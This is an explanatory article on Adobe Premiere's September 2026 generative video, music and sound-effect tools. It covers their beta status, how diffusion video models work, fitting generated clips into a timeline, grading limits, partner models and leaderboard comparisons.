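# Generative video, music and sound effects in Adobe Premiere: the September 2026 update

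## What Adobe released, and the background needed to follow it

Adobe Premiere is a video editing program that professionals use for films, television, advertising and online video. On September 8, 2026, Adobe added tools that generate footage and sound effects from a written description and place them directly in the edit. Editors could already generate such material on websites, including Adobe's own, and import the files. Now they can generate it in Premiere, alongside the shots it has to match.

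The day's announcement, Adobe's *Generate and create directly in your timeline with new AI-powered innovations*, groups four generators under the name Generative Media Tool. Generate Video and Generate Sound Effects shipped in the released version of Premiere, while Generate Music and Generate Soundscape were in beta. Generate Soundscape layers background ambience and timed sound effects for a scene. Adobe also put three AI tools for recorded sound into public beta.

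After Effects, Adobe's motion-graphics program, got an AI Assistant in public beta. The Assistant is a chat panel that carries out requests by operating the program's own functions. Premiere's AI Assistant had already been in public beta since June. The announcement also covered Color Mode, a color-grading workspace that left beta in November, and Frame.io Mounted Storage, which streams footage from the cloud onto the timeline.

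### The programs and the vocabulary of editing

Premiere is a non-linear editor. Cuts do not alter the recorded files, because the program stores them as a list of instructions for which piece of which file plays when. The user can therefore change any edit until exporting the finished film. After Effects is used to change what appears within a shot. Beier (2026), in *After Effects 27*, describes it as a compositing, animation and motion-graphics application. Compositing means layering several images into one frame.

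Adobe uses the name Firefly for both its own family of generative models and the web application it has built around them. The application also offers other companies' models, which Adobe calls partner models, so a clip "made in Firefly" may have come from a Google or Runway model.

Editors do most of their work in Premiere on the timeline, where clips of picture and sound are arranged in time order from left to right. The clips sit on tracks, which are horizontal lanes stacked one above another. Where two picture tracks overlap, the viewer normally sees the upper one; sound tracks all play together. A sequence is one edited timeline with its own frame size, aspect ratio (width to height) and frame rate (frames per second). One project can hold several sequences, such as a widescreen cut for television and a vertical cut for phones, and a generated shot has to suit the sequence it is used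 in.

B-roll is supplementary footage, which editors can use to hide a cut. Suppose an editor joins two sentences that a baker spoke a minute apart in an interview. The baker's head jumps at the cut, so the editor places a shot of hands kneading dough on the track above while the voice continues underneath. If the crew never filmed the hands, the editor has nothing to cover the cut. The first example in Adobe's announcement is a missing b-roll shot over an awkward transition.

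### What has left beta since September

Adobe distributes beta versions of Premiere and After Effects as separate programs, which get features before the released versions do. It also labels individual features "beta." The distinction hardly mattered on September 8, when Digital Production's *Adobe Puts a Prompt Layer Across Pro Video* (2026) listed two generators as available and the rest of the AI features as in beta. Most of the list changed on November 10, when Adobe presented version 27.0 of Premiere and After Effects at MAX, its yearly conference.

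| Feature | What it does | September 8, 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate Video | Makes a shot from a prompt, with stills from the project as a guide | Released in Premiere 26.5 | Released |
| Generate Sound Effects | Makes a sound from a prompt, with an optional voice recording as a guide | Released in Premiere 26.5 | Released; 27.0 added a Sync to Video button |
| Generate Music | Makes original music, with control of tempo and looping | Beta | Released in Premiere 27.0 |
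| Generate Soundscape | Analyzes up to 15 seconds of video and builds matching layers of sound | Beta | Released in Premiere 27.0 |
| Generate Image | Makes a still image from a prompt | Not in the update | Released in Premiere 27.0 |
| Enhance Audio | Gives separate control of dialogue, music, ambience and effects within one clip | Public beta | Released in Premiere 27.0 |
| Separate Crosstalk | Puts two overlapping speakers on separate tracks | Public beta | Released in Premiere 27.0 |
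| Dynamic Auto Ducking | Balances music against speech and adjusts after later edits | Public beta | Released in Premiere 27.0 as Auto Ducking |
| AI Assistant in Premiere | Carries out typed requests in a project | Public beta since June | Included in 27.0, still with signs of a beta |
| AI Assistant in After Effects | Carries out typed requests in a project | Public beta, new that day | Included in After Effects 27.0; beta label unclear |

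There is good evidence that the generators and the audio tools are not in beta. Adobe's (2026) Premiere release notes, last updated on November 18, list all of them as features of 27.0 and don't mention a beta. *Welcome to Adobe Premiere 27.0!*, Monahan's November 10 post on the company's forum, also lists them without a beta label. Stout's *Adobe MAX 2026 Premiere updates*, from the same day, labels the Assistants and an object-removal tool called Generative Remove as beta, but not music, soundscape or the audio tools, which suggests that the missing label is not an oversight. It also names a tool called Separate Sound Source, which does not appear in Adobe's notes for 27.0.

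Sources differ on whether the Assistants are still in beta. Adobe's MAX press release (2026) called the technology behind them "now available" in Premiere and After Effects, while Stout labelled both Assistants beta. Adobe's *Premiere AI Assistant overview* (2026), updated on November 23, still asks users for feedback to improve the Assistant "during the beta". Adobe's *After Effects AI Assistant overview* (2026) does not include that phrase, though it calls the credit rates introductory. The most likely explanation is that both Assistants now come with the released programs and that Adobe regards at least Premiere's as unfinished.

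Adobe's *What's new in After Effects* (2026) lists the Assistant under version 27.0, not September's 26.5, so artists needed the beta program to try it in September. Version 27.0 began to reach users a few days before MAX. Adobe's *After Effects 2027 (27.0) is on its way!*, dated November 7, describes a staged rollout.

The Generative Media Tool still had faults after its release. Three small updates to Premiere followed 26.5, and the first, 26.5.1, only made it clearer what the tool generates and what credits it uses. Version 27.0 fixed more than a dozen faults in the tool, including one that could leave placeholders in the sequence after a generation failed for lack of credits.

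The new version also runs on fewer computers. According to Monahan, it requires either Windows 11 version 24H2 or later with a supported graphics processor, or a Mac with Apple's own chips and macOS 15. Editors on Intel-based Macs therefore cannot install 27.0 or use the released versions of the music and soundscape generators.

### Two years of smaller steps

Adobe had been working toward this since October 2024, when it added Generative Extend to the Premiere beta. In the version *Now in Beta* (Shah, 2024) describes, the editor dragged the edge of a clip past the end of the recording, and a Firefly model generated up to two more seconds of video or ten of audio. The source had to be at least two seconds long for video and three for audio.

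The first version accepted only widescreen footage at 1280x720 or 1920x1080 pixels, at 12 to 30 frames per second, in standard dynamic range. By design, extending a line of dialogue added room tone, the background sound of the place, but no new words. Adobe also excluded music because of possible copyright problems.

Generative Extend left beta in April 2025 with version 25.2. By then it could generate in 4K, according to techyes' *Adobe premiere pro generative extend generally available*, but the two-second limit on picture remained. Eight days after Shah's post, a user had complained that the tool did not accept interlaced footage, an older television format that records each frame as two interleaved halves. Adobe lists support for interlaced footage among the changes in 26.5, nearly two years after the complaint, along with support for any aspect ratio, high dynamic range and up to 60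 frames per second. Since version 27.0, Premiere can also use the tool for transitions. A dissolve, in which one shot fades into the next, needs spare frames beyond the cut, and Premiere can generate them when the recording is too short.

Extending a clip is much easier than generating a new shot. The real frames just before the added section establish the people, lighting and movement, which gives the model far more to work from than it has for a new shot. It also only has to generate two seconds of video.

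Adobe first built its generators for whole shots and music in Firefly. In October 2025 it added Generate Soundtrack to the web application as a public beta. OWC's *The Latest Updates to Adobe Firefly and Premiere* describes it as a tool that composes a track for a video from the mood and energy the user asks for. Editors still had to transfer generated files from Firefly to Premiere. Adobe (2025) explained in a November 2025 post on version 25.6 that an editor could generate a clip on the Firefly website, right-click it and send it to Premiere without downloading it by hand, and suggested filling b-roll gaps this way.

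On June 18, 2026, Adobe announced AI Assistants for Premiere and four other programs (Adobe, 2026). Televisual and WinBuzzer's *Adobe Opens Creative Cloud AI Assistant Public Beta* (2026) reported that the assistants were in public beta and that the After Effects version was in private beta. The Generative Media Tool entered the Premiere beta in July. It generated only video and sound effects, according to Digital Production's *Adobe Premiere Beta Adds Generative Media Tool*. Adobe released the same two generators on September 8, after about two months of public testing.

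Firefly's own audio tools left beta in August. The Next Web's *Adobe Firefly can now generate music, speech and sound effects* reports that each type of audio has its own Adobe model: the Firefly Music Model, the Firefly Speech Model, and the Firefly Audio Model for sound effects. Generate Music was out of beta on the web a few weeks before it appeared as a beta in Premiere, which suggests Adobe was still testing how the generator worked on the timeline more than its ability to produce music.

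### How a diffusion model makes a clip out of noise

Most current image and video generators, and many sound generators, are diffusion models or closely related to them. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until a picture or a sound is left. This general method explains much of how such tools behave, but it is not a description of any one Adobe or partner model. Adobe has published little about its production models, and the partner models each have their own design.

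Training runs in the opposite direction, from a clean clip to noise. To a computer a clip is a long list of numbers. Call it x₀, and call a list of random numbers of the same length ε. The training program mixes the two:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

Here t is the step, and aₜ falls from nearly 1 at the first step, where the clip is almost clean, to nearly 0 at the last, where only noise remains. At aₜ = 0.25 the clip has a weight of 0.5 and the noise a weight of about 0.87, so that little beyond the large shapes survives. A neural network, f, receives the mixture, the step number and a description c of the clip. Its task is to estimate the noise. The score for its errors, called the loss, is the squared difference between the true noise and the estimate:

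loss = average of ‖ε − f(xₜ, t, c)‖²

Training adjusts the network to reduce this average, which is taken over many clips, steps and draws of noise. Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel introduced this simple form of the loss in 2020.

Estimating noise may look like a roundabout way to learn what footage looks like, but the first equation links the two. Given the mixture and the noise, simple algebra gives the clip:

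estimate of x₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · f(xₜ, t, c)) / √aₜ

To generate a new clip, the program starts with pure random noise and removes it in steps, running the network again at each step. Removing all the noise at once would produce a blur, because many clips fit a very noisy input about equally well, and the estimate with the smallest squared error is roughly their average. Each step rules out some of the possibilities, and the detail appears last. Starting from different noise produces a different clip from the same prompt, which is why such tools can offer several variations on one request.

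Running diffusion on video takes a lot of computation, because five seconds at 1920x1080 pixels and 24 frames per second come to about 746 million numbers. Designers therefore usually train a second network to compress the footage, run the diffusion on the compressed version and expand the result at the end.

Conditioning means steering the generation with an input, the c in the formulas. If the input is text, another network turns the prompt into numbers that f can use at every step. The input can also be a still frame or a sound envelope, which is the curve of a recording's loudness over time. A reference frame in Generate Video and a voice recording in Generate Sound Effects are both conditioning inputs. Training pairs clips with such inputs, so the network's estimate of the most likely noise comes to depend on them.

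Left at that, a model often follows its prompt only loosely. A common remedy, from Ho and Tim Salimans, is called classifier-free guidance. In training, the designers blank out the description for a share of the examples, so that the same network also learns to work without one. In generation the program asks for both estimates at each step and exaggerates the difference between them:

guided estimate = f(xₜ, t, nothing) + w · [f(xₜ, t, c) − f(xₜ, t, nothing)]

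The number w sets the strength of the guidance. Suppose that for one value in the clip the network estimates noise of 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. At w = 1 the guided estimate is 0.5. At w = 3 it is 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.1, well above both of the network's estimates. Higher values of w keep the result closer to the prompt but reduce variety, and very high ones produce harsh, oversaturated images. Even then, the prompt or the reference frame only makes some results more probable than others, so the formula doesn't guarantee that a generated shot of the baker's hands will show the same hands or the same kitchen.

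## How Premiere turns a timeline gap into a generated clip

An editor who needs the missing shot of the baker's hands starts with the Generative Media Tool in Premiere's toolbar. It shares a button with Generative Extend, and a long press switches between them, according to the September report by ProVideo Coalition (2026), a news site for video professionals. The editor then drags across empty space on a track to mark the range where the new material should go. ProVideo Coalition found that double-clicking the empty space also worked in the July beta.

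The range behaves much like a clip. Digital Production reports that the editor can move it, trim its ends and snap it to the neighboring shots, so it can fill the gap to the exact frame. Premiere shows the controls for generating video when the range is on a video track and those for sound when it is on an audio track.

### From the range to the request

A floating panel, the generative task bar, opens beside the range. It has a field for the prompt and, for video, a menu of models. The user chooses the model early because that choice determines which resolutions, aspect ratios, frame rates and durations are available.

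Some models also have a seed setting, according to *How to Generate B-Roll and Sound Effects in Premiere Pro* (2026), a guide from Vagon, which rents out cloud workstations. A seed is a number that a program uses to compute its random starting noise. Fixing the seed keeps the noise the same, so an editor can change one word of the prompt and see the effect of that change more clearly.

Premiere takes the settings from the sequence, so the editor does not have to specify, for example, that the video is vertical. ProVideo Coalition's September report concludes that the clip therefore comes out at the right resolution and aspect ratio. But Adobe's *Generative Media Tool (beta) FAQ*, last updated on July 20, promises only that Premiere matches the sequence to the model's "nearest available option", which may differ noticeably from the sequence's settings.

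The editor can also add reference frames by using an eyedropper to click a picture in the timeline or in the Program Monitor, the window that plays the sequence. The task bar shows how many credits the chosen model and settings will use, and the editor then clicks Generate.

### What goes to the cloud

Premiere sends each request to a cloud service, which does all the generation, so the tool needs an internet connection. According to Adobe's FAQ, the models receive the text prompt and any reference images or videos, which Adobe describes as the minimum they need. A video request without references should therefore send no footage.

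Using reference frames uploads images from the project, and even a single still from an unreleased film may be confidential. Vagon advises editors to check contracts and non-disclosure agreements before uploading such material, even though Adobe promises not to train models on it. Generative Extend always needs some footage, and ProVideo Coalition explained at the time of the first beta that it uploaded a couple of seconds of the clip.

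Generate Soundscape and the Sync to Video button for sound effects both depend on the picture above the range, so Premiere must either upload some of that footage or analyze it locally first. Adobe's July FAQ predates both features and does not explain which method Premiere uses.

Premiere does the rest on the editor's own computer. It reads the sequence settings, samples the reference frames, puts the finished clip on the timeline, and handles playback, effects and export. A more powerful computer speeds up these tasks but, as Vagon points out, does not make the generation faster or better.

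### What comes back, and what Premiere keeps

Premiere places the result on the timeline as a clip. Adobe calls it "fully editable", meaning the editor can trim it, move it, change its color and add effects, as with recorded footage. But the objects in the picture are not separate layers, so if a third hand appears at the edge of the baker's table, the editor has to crop the shot, paint the hand out or generate the clip again.

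Premiere saves the file in a generation folder associated with the project and lists it in the Generation history bin (a bin is a folder inside the project). It also keeps the variations the editor did not choose. For example, sound effects come in sets of four, and all four stay with the project.

Editors can choose where the folder goes, according to Digital Production. For Generative Extend, the setting is under Scratch Disks in the project settings, according to a post on Adobe Community. The newer tool probably uses the same setting. The folder belongs in the production's backups, because generated shots have no second copy on a camera card. Once the files are on disk, the editor can keep cutting with them offline.

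Pennington reports in *Premiere's new AI tools, explained by Adobe* that every generated clip has an icon. Clicking it reopens the task bar with the original prompt, settings and reference frames, so the editor can change the request and try again. Digital Production adds that the icon still works when a colleague receives the project. The colleague will also need the generated files, since a Premiere project only links to its media.

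A saved prompt cannot replace the saved file, because a new generation normally starts from new noise and produces a different shot. Using the same seed helps reproduce the shot where the model allows it, but the result may still change if the developer updates the model. If Adobe drops that model from the menu, the request fails.

### A four-second gap in a vertical sequence

Suppose the editor is also cutting the baker's interview for phones. The sequence is 1080 pixels wide and 1920 high, and runs at 30 frames per second. The gap lasts four seconds, or 120 frames. If the chosen model can generate a clip with those dimensions, frame rate and length, the clip fits without changes. Otherwise the editor has to deal with the difference. The menus in the table are invented, because each model has its own and developers change them.

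| Nearest option the model offers | Effect on this gap | What the editor can do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | One second too long | Trim the clip to the best four seconds |
| 3 seconds | One second too short | Pick a longer duration if there is one, slow the clip to 75% speed, or lengthen it with Generative Extend |
| 24 frames per second | Four seconds contain 96 frames, but the gap has room for 120 | Accept repeated frames, have Premiere compute new ones, or speed up the clip |
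| 720 by 1280 pixels | The clip has 44% of the pixels the sequence needs | Enlarge it to 150% and accept a softer picture |
| 1920 by 1080 pixels, widescreen only | Filling the height takes an enlargement to 178%, which leaves about a third of the picture's width in view | Choose another model, or ask for a shot with everything important in the middle |

A clip that is too long is the easiest case, because the editor can choose which second to cut and use the spare frames for a dissolve. Adobe does not explain in the FAQ whether Premiere trims such a clip to the range automatically. A clip that is too short is harder to fit. Slowing a three-second clip to 75% speed makes it last four seconds, but 90 frames then have to fill 120 frame positions, and the movement looks slower than it should.

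Frame rate is easier to overlook, because a clip at the wrong rate still plays for the right length of time. When 24 fps footage is placed in a 30 fps sequence, Premiere by default repeats one frame in every four, which can make a slow, steady camera movement visibly stutter. Premiere can instead estimate how each part of the picture moves and compute new frames in between. That often looks smoother, but it can smear fingers as they pass in front of the dough.

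The editor can also tell Premiere to play the file at 30 frames per second. A five-second clip made at 24 frames per second has 120 frames, exactly enough to fill the gap without repeating any. But the hands move 25% faster, which may look hurried. In a sequence at 25 frames per second, playing the file at the sequence's rate speeds up the movement by only about 4%, which few viewers would notice.

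### H.264 and the trouble with grading

Even a clip of the right size and length can be hard to grade, which means adjusting its color and brightness to match the other shots. In the July beta, all generated video came as H.264 mp4 files. ProVideo Coalition's reviewer wanted professional formats such as 10-bit ProRes, but learned during a demonstration that much of what the tool can deliver depends on the models and may be outside Adobe's control.

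The format does not seem to have changed with the release. Neither Adobe's September announcement nor that month's reports by Digital Production and ProVideo Coalition mention a new one. H.264 is therefore the safest assumption for version 27.0 as well, but an editor can check the properties of a test clip to be sure.

H.264 is a compression format designed for small files. It stores many frames mainly as differences from neighboring frames and throws away fine detail that viewers are unlikely to miss. ProRes, which Apple designed for editing, compresses each frame separately and keeps far more detail. The two may look alike until someone changes the picture. If a colorist brightens a dark corner of the bakery, any blocky patches that H.264 compression left in the shadows get brighter too.

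Color loses more detail than brightness. In most H.264 files, each block of four pixels shares one color value, while in the common ProRes 422 format, every two pixels share one. If a colorist selects the baker's blue apron by its color to change only the apron, the coarser color makes the edge of the selection rougher.

Bit depth is the number of binary digits used for each color value in a pixel. Eight bits allow 2⁸ = 256 levels from dark to light, and ten bits allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024. ProVideo Coalition does not give the bit depth of the generated files, but H.264 mp4 files usually have eight bits, and the reviewer's request for ten bits also suggests that these files have eight.

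The difference shows up in smooth areas. Suppose a plain wall behind the baker brightens gradually from level 100 to level 120 on the 8-bit scale over 960 pixels, half the height of the vertical frame. The wall consists of bands about 48 pixels tall, each one level brighter than the last, which hardly anyone would see. If the colorist then triples the contrast, each band is three levels brighter than its neighbor, and the wall may show stripes, called banding. A 10-bit file could divide the same wall into about 80 steps, each 12 pixels tall. After the same adjustment, each step in brightness would be only a quarter as large.

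Converting the generated file to 10-bit ProRes does not solve this, because the wall still has only its original 20 steps. The conversion can make the clip play more smoothly, and it limits further losses if the editor saves the shot again after adding effects. A little artificial grain can hide the stripes. Generating a shot that is already close to the final look is better still, because it needs only a light grade.

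How much this limit matters depends on where the film will be shown. A phone video will probably end up as 8-bit H.264 anyway. A television drama shot in 10 bits or more may be heavily graded, which makes a generated insert more likely to stand out. Adobe may be able to raise the limit for some models. Generative Extend has supported high dynamic range, which normally needs at least 10 bits, since version 26.5, so the limit may not apply to everything Adobe generates.

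### The old route through the browser

Without the tool, an editor with the same gap would export a still from Premiere, upload it to a generator's website, type the prompt and set the aspect ratio by hand. The editor would then download the clip, import it and place it on the timeline. If the result was disappointing, the editor would have to repeat much of this. Trying another company's model often meant using a second website with its own account and bill.

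The link from the Firefly website had already made it quicker to return to Premiere. In January 2026, Adobe's *New AI-powered video editing tools in Premiere, plus major motion design upgrades* announced a similar link from Firefly Boards, an online workspace for laying out scenes and ideas. Users could send one or more items from Boards to the open project with one click.

The Generative Media Tool also handles sending material to the model, since Premiere now supplies the sequence settings and lets the editor pick reference frames directly from the cut. This saves the most time when a shot takes several attempts, which ProVideo Coalition's reviewer regards as normal for generated video. The same model should do about as well on a website if it gets the same frames and settings. Editors who already subscribe to a partner's own service may have a reason to keep using it in a browser, because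 Adobe does not accept those subscriptions inside its programs.

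## Generating video that fits the surrounding shots

A generated clip can have the right length, size and frame rate and still look wrong between recorded shots. In a new view of the baker's street, the sun may shine from the wrong side, or the shop next door may have an extra window. Adobe addresses this by giving the video model stills from the project.

In its September announcement, Adobe promised footage that "better matches the visual context of the surrounding edit". Pennington, who interviewed Adobe product specialist Anton Knoblach, goes further, saying that the clip matches the project's color grade, lens characteristics, lighting and aspect ratio. Pennington's list does not include the location or anything moving in it.

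### From one picture to 120 frames

Video models usually remove noise from all the frames of a clip together to keep details consistent. If an image model generated each frame separately, each would start from its own noise, and a baker's apron might have two pockets in one frame and three in the next.

They do this on compressed footage. Most leading models now compress height, width and time together, according to Activant Capital, an investment firm that has surveyed the field. A weak compression network will make the video blurry, jerky or flickering, however good the rest of the model is.

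The compressed version is called the latent, and the possible latents make up the latent space. Several published models shrink width and height by a factor of eight and time by about four, and store 16 numbers at each remaining position. Five seconds of widescreen video at 24 frames per second then becomes a grid of 240 × 135 × 30 positions, or 15.6 million numbers instead of 746 million. Small lettering and thin, fast-moving objects are hard to restore because each position stands for 64 pixels over about four frames.

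The denoising network also needs a way to keep the apron the same from frame to frame. Most current designs use attention, which lets each part of the clip draw on the others. The network groups the latent into small blocks, or tokens. For each token i it computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, which are all lists of numbers. It then mixes the values:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · vⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

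Here d is the length of each query and key list. The weight wᵢⱼ is large when the query of token i matches the key of token j, so a token on the apron in the last frame can take much of its information from the apron in the first frame. Training adjusts the queries and keys until useful matches get large weights, without anyone labeling the apron for the network.

Attention across space and time requires a lot of computation. If each token covers two by two positions, the example has 243,000 tokens and about 59 billion pairs to compare, in every attention layer and at every denoising step. Some designs reduce this to about 2 billion pairs by alternating between attention within one frame and attention at one position across all frames. This makes it harder to follow an object that crosses the picture, because the object keeps changing position. With full attention, doubling the length of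 a clip quadruples the number of pairs, which helps explain why generators offer clips that last seconds rather than minutes.

### How a still steers the clip

The compression network also turns a reference frame into a latent. In a common design, the program puts that latent in the first time slot, fills the other slots with noise and adds a mask that marks the first slot as given. At each denoising step, every later frame can draw on the reference frame through attention. A reference for the last frame works the same way, with its latent in the last slot. If the editor supplies both, the model has to generate motion that connects them, and many different motions may fit.

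Reference images can also be supplied without a set position in the video. The network then uses their colors, objects and style but does not have to reproduce any of them as a frame. According to Vagon's summary of Adobe's instructions, Premiere accepts a first frame, a first and last frame, or one or more references with no set position. Vagon recommends a sharp frame that shows the subject clearly, and advises against mixing references in which the subject's shape or lighting differs.

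### The baker's street from a new angle

Suppose the crew filmed the bakery from across the street, and the editor now wants a shot of the same street from a few meters further along. If the editor uses a frame from the original shot as the first frame, the clip will start at the old camera position, so the editor would have to ask for a camera move and trim off the beginning. Using the frame as a free reference instead allows a new angle from the start, but the clip may match the original less closely.

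In either case, the still provides the color of the bricks, the stripes of the awning, the softness of the light and the contrast of the grade. As a first frame, it also fixes the framing at the start.

The still does not determine the scene's geometry. In a simple camera, a point X meters to one side and Z meters away appears F · X / Z pixels from the center of the picture, where F is the focal length in pixels. Doubling both X and Z leaves the point in the same place in the picture, so a thin lamppost nearby can look identical to a thick one farther away.

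The difference appears when the camera moves. If it moves b meters sideways, a point Z meters away shifts by F · b / Z pixels in the picture. With F = 1,500 and a move of two meters, a lamppost five meters away shifts by 600 pixels and the bakery front, 20 meters away, by 150. If the clip moves the lamppost as though it were eight meters away, the lamppost shifts by only 375 pixels and ends up in front of the wrong part of the bakery. The clip may look natural on its own, because the error shows only beside a recorded shot from the same spot.

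Video models normally produce movement like that in their training footage, rather than calculating such distances explicitly. The result is often close to correct for an ordinary street, where lampposts and doors have familiar sizes. But as the camera moves, the part of the street that the van hid comes into view, and the model has to invent it.

A view from the bakery's doorway would be harder still. Almost everything in it was behind the original camera, so the model has to make up the whole opposite row of buildings. A second shot from the doorway starts from new noise, so it may show different buildings. To reduce this problem, the editor can use a frame of the first generated shot as a reference for the second, or choose a recorded frame that shows the other side of the street, if the crew shot one.

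A single still also contains little information about motion. It may show a bus at the curb but not whether the bus is arriving or leaving. The prompt can specify which, but Vagon advises checking that movement in the new clip follows the direction of the surrounding shots.

Digital Production similarly notes that a matching palette does not guarantee correct geography, geometry, continuity over time, accurate branding or plausible physics. Errors in these matter less in a brief insert behind a title than in a close-up of a jacket, where its maker would notice small mistakes.

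Editors can check for some of these errors more cheaply with Premiere's image generator. They can generate a still of the street, check the buildings, and then use the still as the first frame of a video. They can spot an extra window in the still before paying for any video, but they have to generate the video to see how the lamppost moves.

### The models Premiere offers now

Digital Production published a September screenshot of Premiere's model menu, which showed Firefly Video, Veo 3.1, Kling 3.0 and Runway Gen-4.5. The list has since changed. Adobe's overview of partner models, updated on December 4, lists 11 for Generate Video in Premiere: three versions of Kling, four of Luma's Ray, two of Google's Veo, Google's Gemini Omni Flash, and ByteDance's Dreamina Seedance 2.0.

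Adobe's overview lists Runway's Gen-4.5 for Firefly but not for Premiere, where the only Runway model listed makes still images. Adobe may have withdrawn Gen-4.5 from Premiere or just left it off the overview. Its July FAQ didn't name Runway among the video options either, although the September announcement did. Editors who need Gen-4.5 can check the menu in their own copy of Premiere.

Several newer models are available in Firefly but not on Premiere's list. At MAX, Adobe (2026) named Kling 4.0 and Seedance 2.5 among Firefly's recent additions, and the December overview also lists Gemini Omni Flash 1.2 there. Kling 4.0 Omni and Seedance 2.5 can make clips of up to 30 seconds. Editors still have to use a browser to access any of these models.

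Adobe's *Generate videos using partner models*, last updated in August, is the best guide to the partner models' limits, but it describes the Firefly web application, so Premiere's menus may differ. The limits of Adobe's own model are less clear. Digital Trends reported that the first beta generated clips of up to five seconds at 720p and 24 frames per second, each in about a minute and a half. TechRadar's *Adobe Firefly unveils first video generation model* later reported five seconds at 1080p, with 4K planned. The Firefly row in the table uses these older figures, which may be out of date.

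| Model | Listed for video in Premiere | Longest clip | Resolution and frame rate | Reference frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefly Video | Yes, as Adobe's own model | 5 seconds at launch | 1080p at launch; 24 fps in the first beta | Accepts images |
| Google Veo 3.1 | Yes | 8 seconds | 720p or 1080p, 24 fps | First and last frame, or up to three free references |
| Google Gemini Omni Flash | Yes | Adobe gives no figure | 720p, 24 fps | First frame, or up to four free references |
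| Kling 2.5 Turbo | Yes | 5 seconds | 1080p, 24 fps | First frame, which is compulsory |
| Kling 3.0 and 3.0 Omni | Yes | 15 seconds | 720p or 1080p, 24 fps | First frame, plus reusable characters and objects |
| Luma Ray3 | Yes | 10 seconds | 360p to 1080p, 24 fps | First and last frame |
| Luma Ray3.14 | Yes | 5 seconds by default | 720p to 4K, 24 fps | First and last frame |
| Runway Gen-4.5 | No, though in the September menu | 10 seconds | 720p, 24 fps | First frame |
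| Seedance 2.0 | Yes | Adobe gives no figure | 480p to 1080p | Accepts references |

Every partner model whose frame rate Adobe's guide lists generates video at 24 frames per second. The phone version of the baker's interview is at 30, so the editor will probably have to deal with the mismatch whichever of these models produces the clip.

The vertical frame narrows the choice of model further. Runway Gen-4.5 offers only widescreen. Veo 3.1 can make vertical video, but its free references work only for eight-second widescreen clips. An editor who wants a vertical clip of the street from a new angle therefore has to start from a fixed frame in Veo or choose another model.

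Kling 3.0 has the longest clips in the table and can split one generation into up to five shots, each with its own prompt and duration. The user can also define a character or object from a front view and up to three other angles. These angles supply some of the geometry missing from a single still, at least for a person or a product.

Luma's models allow the widest range of frame shapes, from ultra-wide to ultra-tall. Adobe lists a high-dynamic-range version of Ray3.14 for Premiere, which may not produce the eight-bit files that make other generated clips hard to grade.

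### What the blind votes measure

ProVideo Coalition's reviewer wished for some way to know which model was better before spending credits. The nearest thing to an answer is a public ranking based on blind votes. The voter gets two clips made from the same input, without the models' names, and picks one. The site turns many such choices into a rating for each model, usually on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. On that scale, the probability that voters prefer model A to model B is

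P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the ratings. In the basic system, the program updates the ratings after each vote:

new R_A = old R_A + K · (S − P)

S is 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses, and K sets how much a single vote counts. An unexpected win therefore raises a rating more than an expected one. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. A model rated 400 points higher than another should win about 91% of votes, while a 30-point lead should win only about 54%. PonPon's *AI Video Benchmarks Explained*, a vendor's guide, treats models within 30 to 50 points of each other as practically tied.

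Arena's (2026) image-to-video ranking, published on December 1, is based on almost 2.7 million votes for 51 models. Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash leads with a score of 1,510, followed by Kling 4.0 with 1,498 and MiniMax H3 and Seedance 2.5 with 1,495 each. Of the top eight, only Seedance 2.0, in seventh place with 1,479, is on Adobe's list of models for Premiere. The disadvantage is smaller than it appears, because under the rating formula the leader would get only about 54% of the votes in a matchup with Seedance 2.0.

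Smaller differences between the leading models deserve little attention. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, which uses votes from evaluators the company has vetted, puts MiniMax H3 first with 1,140 and Wan 3.0 fifth with 1,127. That 13-point difference corresponds to a vote of about 52 to 48. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Arena results, warns that the votes reflect taste, not absolute ability, and that scores from different boards are not comparable.

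Several of the models that Premiere offers are easier to compare in the August edition of Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*. The last column shows the result of applying the Elo formula to the ratings.

| Model | Rating | 95% margin | Expected share of votes against Veo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0, 720p | 1,191 | ±7 | 65% |
| Gemini Omni Flash | 1,182 | ±8 | 64% |
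| Veo 3.1 | 1,084 | ±7 | – |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 1,073 | ±6 | 48% |
| Kling 3.0, 1080p | 1,072 | ±6 | 48% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni, 1080p | 1,060 | ±7 | 47% |

Seedance 2.0 and Gemini Omni Flash clearly lead this ranking, while Veo and Kling have close enough scores that their controls matter more. Runway and Luma are absent because the ranking covers only models that generate sound with the picture. In Arena's March 2026 text-to-video ranking of 37 models, Runway's only entry came 18th with a score of 1,214 and Luma's better entry came 20th with 1,204, while Google's best model scored 1,381. That ranking tests prompts without a starting image, so it is weaker evidence of how well models use reference frames.

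It is unclear how Firefly compares with the partner models. No Adobe model appears in Arena's December top eight, among the 37 models in March, or among the 31 in the August table. That doesn't necessarily mean Firefly would score poorly, but it leaves Adobe without a public result to compare with the partners' results. Editors may still choose Firefly for legal reasons, since Adobe describes it as commercially safe.

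The votes also don't measure how well a clip fits the shots around it, which matters a great deal in an edit. Voters judge a clip by itself or against a rival, not between two recorded shots of the same street. A dramatic camera move may win votes but be useless for covering a cut in a quiet interview.

### Comparing generated motion with real motion

Physics-IQ, a benchmark that Saman Motamed and colleagues published in 2025, comes closer to testing whether a clip continues a real scene correctly. The researchers filmed 66 events, such as falling dominoes and flowing liquids. They recorded each event twice from three angles, for a total of 396 eight-second videos. A model receives the first three seconds, or a single frame if it accepts only stills, and generates the next five.

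A program then compares where, when and how much things move in the generated video with the real recording. Two real takes of the same event always differ slightly, so the researchers defined 100% as the level of agreement between them. The best model, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5% when given several frames and 20.3% when given one. Runway's Gen-3 scored 22.8% from a single frame.

Videos that looked realistic did not reliably get the physics right. OpenAI's Sora made the most realistic-looking videos but scored only 10%. When an AI judge had to tell a real video from one made by Sora, it was right about 56% of the time, little better than chance.

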